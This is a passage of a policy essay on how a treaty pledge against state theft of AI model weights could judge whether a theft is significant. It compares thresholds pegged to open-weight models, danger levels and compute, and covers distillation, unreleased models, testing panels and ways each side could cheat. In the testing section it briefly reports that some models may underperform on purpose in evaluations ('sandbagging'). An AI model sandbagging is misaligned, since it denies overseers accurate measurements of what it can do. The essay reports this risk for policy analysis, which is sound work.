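A threshold pegged to the best open-weight model has a loophole. Suppose a state steals the best closed model in the world and publishes the weights. The stolen model is now the best open-weight model, so it no longer exceeds the threshold and the theft appears minor, even though the thief has given everyone the capability. Thefts of other closed models that are no better than this one would no longer count as significant either.

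A pledge that copied the wording of the EU's exemption would work this way, because the exemption covers any closed model weaker than one that people can download, regardless of how the downloadable model became public. Signatories also have to protect a model only until its weights are publicly available. That makes sense for a security duty, because guarding a file that everyone has is pointless, but it does not work for deciding how serious the original theft was.

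The panel should judge a theft against the open-weight models that existed on the day it happened. It should also count releases that developers had already scheduled. Otherwise, stealing a model a week before its planned release would look far more serious than it was. The panel should ignore any models that came from the theft.

The date of the theft may be uncertain, and a thief would prefer a later one, when free models were better. The theft cannot have happened before the stolen version existed, and access records may narrow the range further. If doubt remains, the panel should probably use the earliest date that fits the evidence, since the victim cannot get the model back.

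For later thefts by other states, however, the leaked model should count as part of the baseline once it is public, because they gain nothing by stealing an equally good one. It should not count for the original thief, which could otherwise steal a model, publish it, then steal a slightly better one and claim that the second theft had added little. The panel should judge that state's thefts together.

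The same problem arises when a developer distils a closed model and publishes the resulting model. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, as American agencies allege, Anthropic's model helped to raise the baseline against which a panel would judge thefts from Anthropic. A panel can exclude a stolen file from the baseline, but it cannot remove any capability Kimi K3 gained from distillation and test what remains.

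It could leave out the whole model when judging a state that knowingly supported the distillation. If Moonshot's models were excluded, the best remaining open-weight model might be Amazon's Ergo, and the head start from stealing the best public model would then exceed a three-month threshold.

This exclusion departs from a pure gain test, because the thief could have used Moonshot's models for free. The justification is that a state should not benefit from its own breach. Similarly, under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use a change of circumstances to leave a treaty if its own breach caused the change. The exclusion should require proof that the state supported the distillation. Otherwise an accusation alone would be enough to lower the baseline.

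### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the choice of test

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why one general score is not enough. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from early September in general ability, but only matches one from June in hacking. Suppose a thief steals a closed model from August that is slightly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but clearly better at hacking. The theft would count as minor under a threshold pegged to a general index, even though the thief now has a model that is better at hacking than any model available for download.

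The removal probably explains only part of this difference, because open-weight models already had a longer lag in hacking than in general ability before Moonshot's removal. But a developer that removed more, for example in biology, could widen the difference much further, so the peg needs a separate baseline for each dangerous skill.

Testing the open-weight model without further training may also set the baseline too low. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can train it further on hacking material, so a thief's alternative to stealing is that model plus whatever skill the thief could cheaply add. A panel should give the model a modest amount of such training before testing it. The parties would have to agree on how much, because a state with enough data and computing power could add almost any skill.

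### Models that outsiders have not seen

A verifier cannot know where the frontier is, because the best models may be unreleased. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the previous night, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra. The public learned this quickly only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

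Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased model identified only as "Model 2". This is more disclosure than most secret projects allow, but it would not let another government place the model on a capability scale. Thirty days is also about a third of the time by which open-weight models currently trail closed ones in general ability.

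Secret models cause the most trouble for a threshold set some months behind the leading model. Suppose the threshold is six months and a company has a secret model three months ahead of the best public one. A stolen model four months behind the best public model is seven months behind the secret one, so the theft meets the threshold only if the secret model is left out. The stolen model's owner would want to leave it out, while the thief's government would want to include it but could not prove it exists. Measuring only from public models avoids this dispute, and stealing a model better than all of them would always meet the threshold.

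If the threshold is pegged to open-weight models, the panel could presume that a finished unreleased model is at least as good as its owner's best public one. If the thief's government disputed this, the owner would have to let the panel test the exact version that was stolen. This would stop companies from passing off a failed experiment as a valuable model. If the threshold is a danger level, a model should count as having reached it when that cannot be ruled out. Otherwise, a theft of Astra in mid-August 2026 would not have counted, because it would have come after OpenAI's warning but before its final decision.

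The table compares the lines on several difficult thefts. It assumes that each has the simplest form, without the remedies above.

| Stolen model | Above 10²⁶ operations | Better overall than the best open-weight model | Less than six months behind the leader | Above a danger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best closed model, which the thief then publishes | Probably significant | Minor once published | Significant | Significant if dangerous |
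| An August model, weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but better at hacking | Depends on its training | Minor | Significant | Significant if its hacking passes the level |
| An unreleased model that is the best in the world | Known only to its owner | Significant, if someone can test it | Significant | Known only after testing |
| A large model from two years ago | Significant | Minor | Minor | Usually minor |

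### Who would measure

Under the Diffusion Rule, exporters could classify their own models or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to do it. If they classified their own, they could use guidance from the bureau or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Relying on American agencies works for one country's export controls, but China would not accept the Department of Energy's opinion on whether a Chinese theft was significant.

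Open-weight models are the easy half of the comparison because each government can download and test them itself. British and American institutes have already tested Chinese models this way. The two sides' results would differ, but experts could repeat each other's tests and find out why.

Testing the stolen model is harder because it requires access to the victim's copy. A panel could run its tests on the victim's machines, so that the weights never left the building. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports are a partial guide to choosing the panel. Reviewers must know how tests can mislead and have no close personal ties to Anthropic's staff, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company. These rules do not protect reviewers from government pressure, so a pledge would also need panel members from third countries whose careers do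 not depend on the US or Chinese government.

Even honest testers can get different results depending on how much effort they put in. In a 2024 review of its own work, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a panel tests the stolen model more carefully than the free one, it will overstate the gap between them. Some models may also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI lists this among the risks it is developing ways to measure.

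The panel would have to update an open-weight peg after every important release, and in 2026 there have sometimes been several in a month. By comparison, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years. They also complained that the AI Office was so short of staff that nobody had the job of following the frontier.

### How each side could cheat

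Before a theft, a company may want its model to be classed below a danger level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, explains that under the old rules, reaching a higher threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive protections or pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. After a theft, the company's home government would want to claim that the model had been above the level all along. The panel should therefore give most weight to what the company recorded before anyone knew of the theft.

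The victim's government could also keep the open-weight baseline low by discouraging domestic companies from publishing strong models, or by insisting on a benchmark on which their closed models do especially well.

A state planning a theft would want the baseline to be high. Its developers could raise it by tuning an open-weight model to the agreed tests, as some developers may already do with public tests. Using private questions and replacing them regularly would make tuning harder, though both governments would have to trust whoever wrote them.

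Separate baselines for dangerous skills could also give developers a reason to publish dangerous models. When Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, it kept the free baseline for hacking lower than it would otherwise have been. Under a pledge, that would make more Chinese thefts of hacking ability count as significant. If a Chinese developer instead published the most dangerous hacking model it could build, it would raise the baseline, and fewer of those thefts would count. A pledge is unlikely to be the main influence on what companies publish, but it should not reward reckless releases.

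### Combining two lines

A combined rule would count a theft as significant if the stolen model was above the open-weight baseline *or* above a danger level. The baseline would cover a model that gives its owner a broad economic or military lead without having any single alarming skill. The danger level would cover the August model in the table, whose hacking ability is not reflected in its general score. The theft of a dangerous model would still count even if the model was later published and the panel made a mistake about the date.

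The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, controlled a closed model only if it was above both 10²⁶ operations and the open-weight line. Requiring both suits a trade rule, since each unnecessary control loses companies sales. There is more reason for a pledge to count the theft of a model that meets either test, because the loss is permanent. But if the pledge counted too many thefts, the victim could abandon it over losses that made little difference.

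The simple combined rule counts too many thefts as significant. A stolen model could be above a danger level that several open-weight models had already passed, in which case the thief would gain nothing. The rule should ignore a danger level once an open-weight model has reached it, if that model did not come from the theft and the panel has confirmed the result. This exception restores some of the incentive to publish dangerous models. The parties could reduce that incentive by having the danger level lapse only several months after such a release.

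With that exception, the general baseline can have a margin equal to a three-month head start. Stealing today's best public model would probably fall short of that margin, but the theft could still be significant because of the model's hacking ability if no free model had reached the agreed level.

A rule that covers a general index and five dangerous skills would require the panel to make six comparisons instead of one, and few officials could apply it from memory. If each comparison had a 10% chance of wrongly classing a minor theft as significant, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. In practice the errors would overlap and the chance would be lower, but a pledge with many tests would need stronger evidence on each.

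Complicated rules also lead to drafting mistakes. The Diffusion Rule let developers add a limited amount of training to an open-weight model without making it subject to export controls. The basic limit was 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the explanation at the front of the rule but 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the legal text. A court or an official correction can resolve such a discrepancy in a domestic rule, but if a pledge between rivals contained one, each side would cite the number it preferred.

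The panel could keep a regularly updated register that lists each public closed model as protected or not, with the date, so officials would only have to look up whether a stolen model was protected. For unreleased models, companies could deposit sealed test results with the panel, to be opened only after a theft. A state considering stealing a public model could check the register to see whether the theft would end the pledge. This would help a thief somewhat, but it would also make the deterrent clear.

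### Secrets and training data

Training methods and datasets have no benchmark scores, so most of these thresholds do not apply to them directly. A fixed compute threshold does not work for methods either, because a method is not itself trained. A ratio works better, so the parties could count a stolen method as significant if it multiplies the thief's effective compute by more than an agreed factor, such as two.

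A secret method is best compared with the best published method, just as stolen weights are compared with the best open-weight model. The Diffusion Rule's reference to the most efficient published methods suggests a similar standard, though the bureau used it to classify models. A panel could compare the two methods by training small models with each, and could compare a stolen dataset with the best free one in the same way. As with weights, the panel should ignore anything that became public through the theft, because otherwise a thief could excuse the theft by publishing the method.

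Age is easier to check than gain, because the developer's records would show when it first used a method or dataset, and nobody would have to run an experiment. A pledge could protect methods and datasets for a set number of months after that date, as the one-kilobyte threshold does with its one-month window. But methods stay useful for such different lengths of time that the panel should decide a case by age only when it cannot measure the gain.

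Danger levels apply to some data. A collection of hacking exercises or unpublished results on dangerous viruses could give a model a skill that no free dataset provides, even if it hardly changed the model's general score. By Moonshot's figures, leaving out the cyberattack material lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on one hacking test by 9.5 percentage points, which is a rough measure of what that material would have added. A panel could make the same comparison by training a small model with and without the stolen data. Most training methods have no comparable danger level, because the same method can teach a model to write poetry or to break into a bank.
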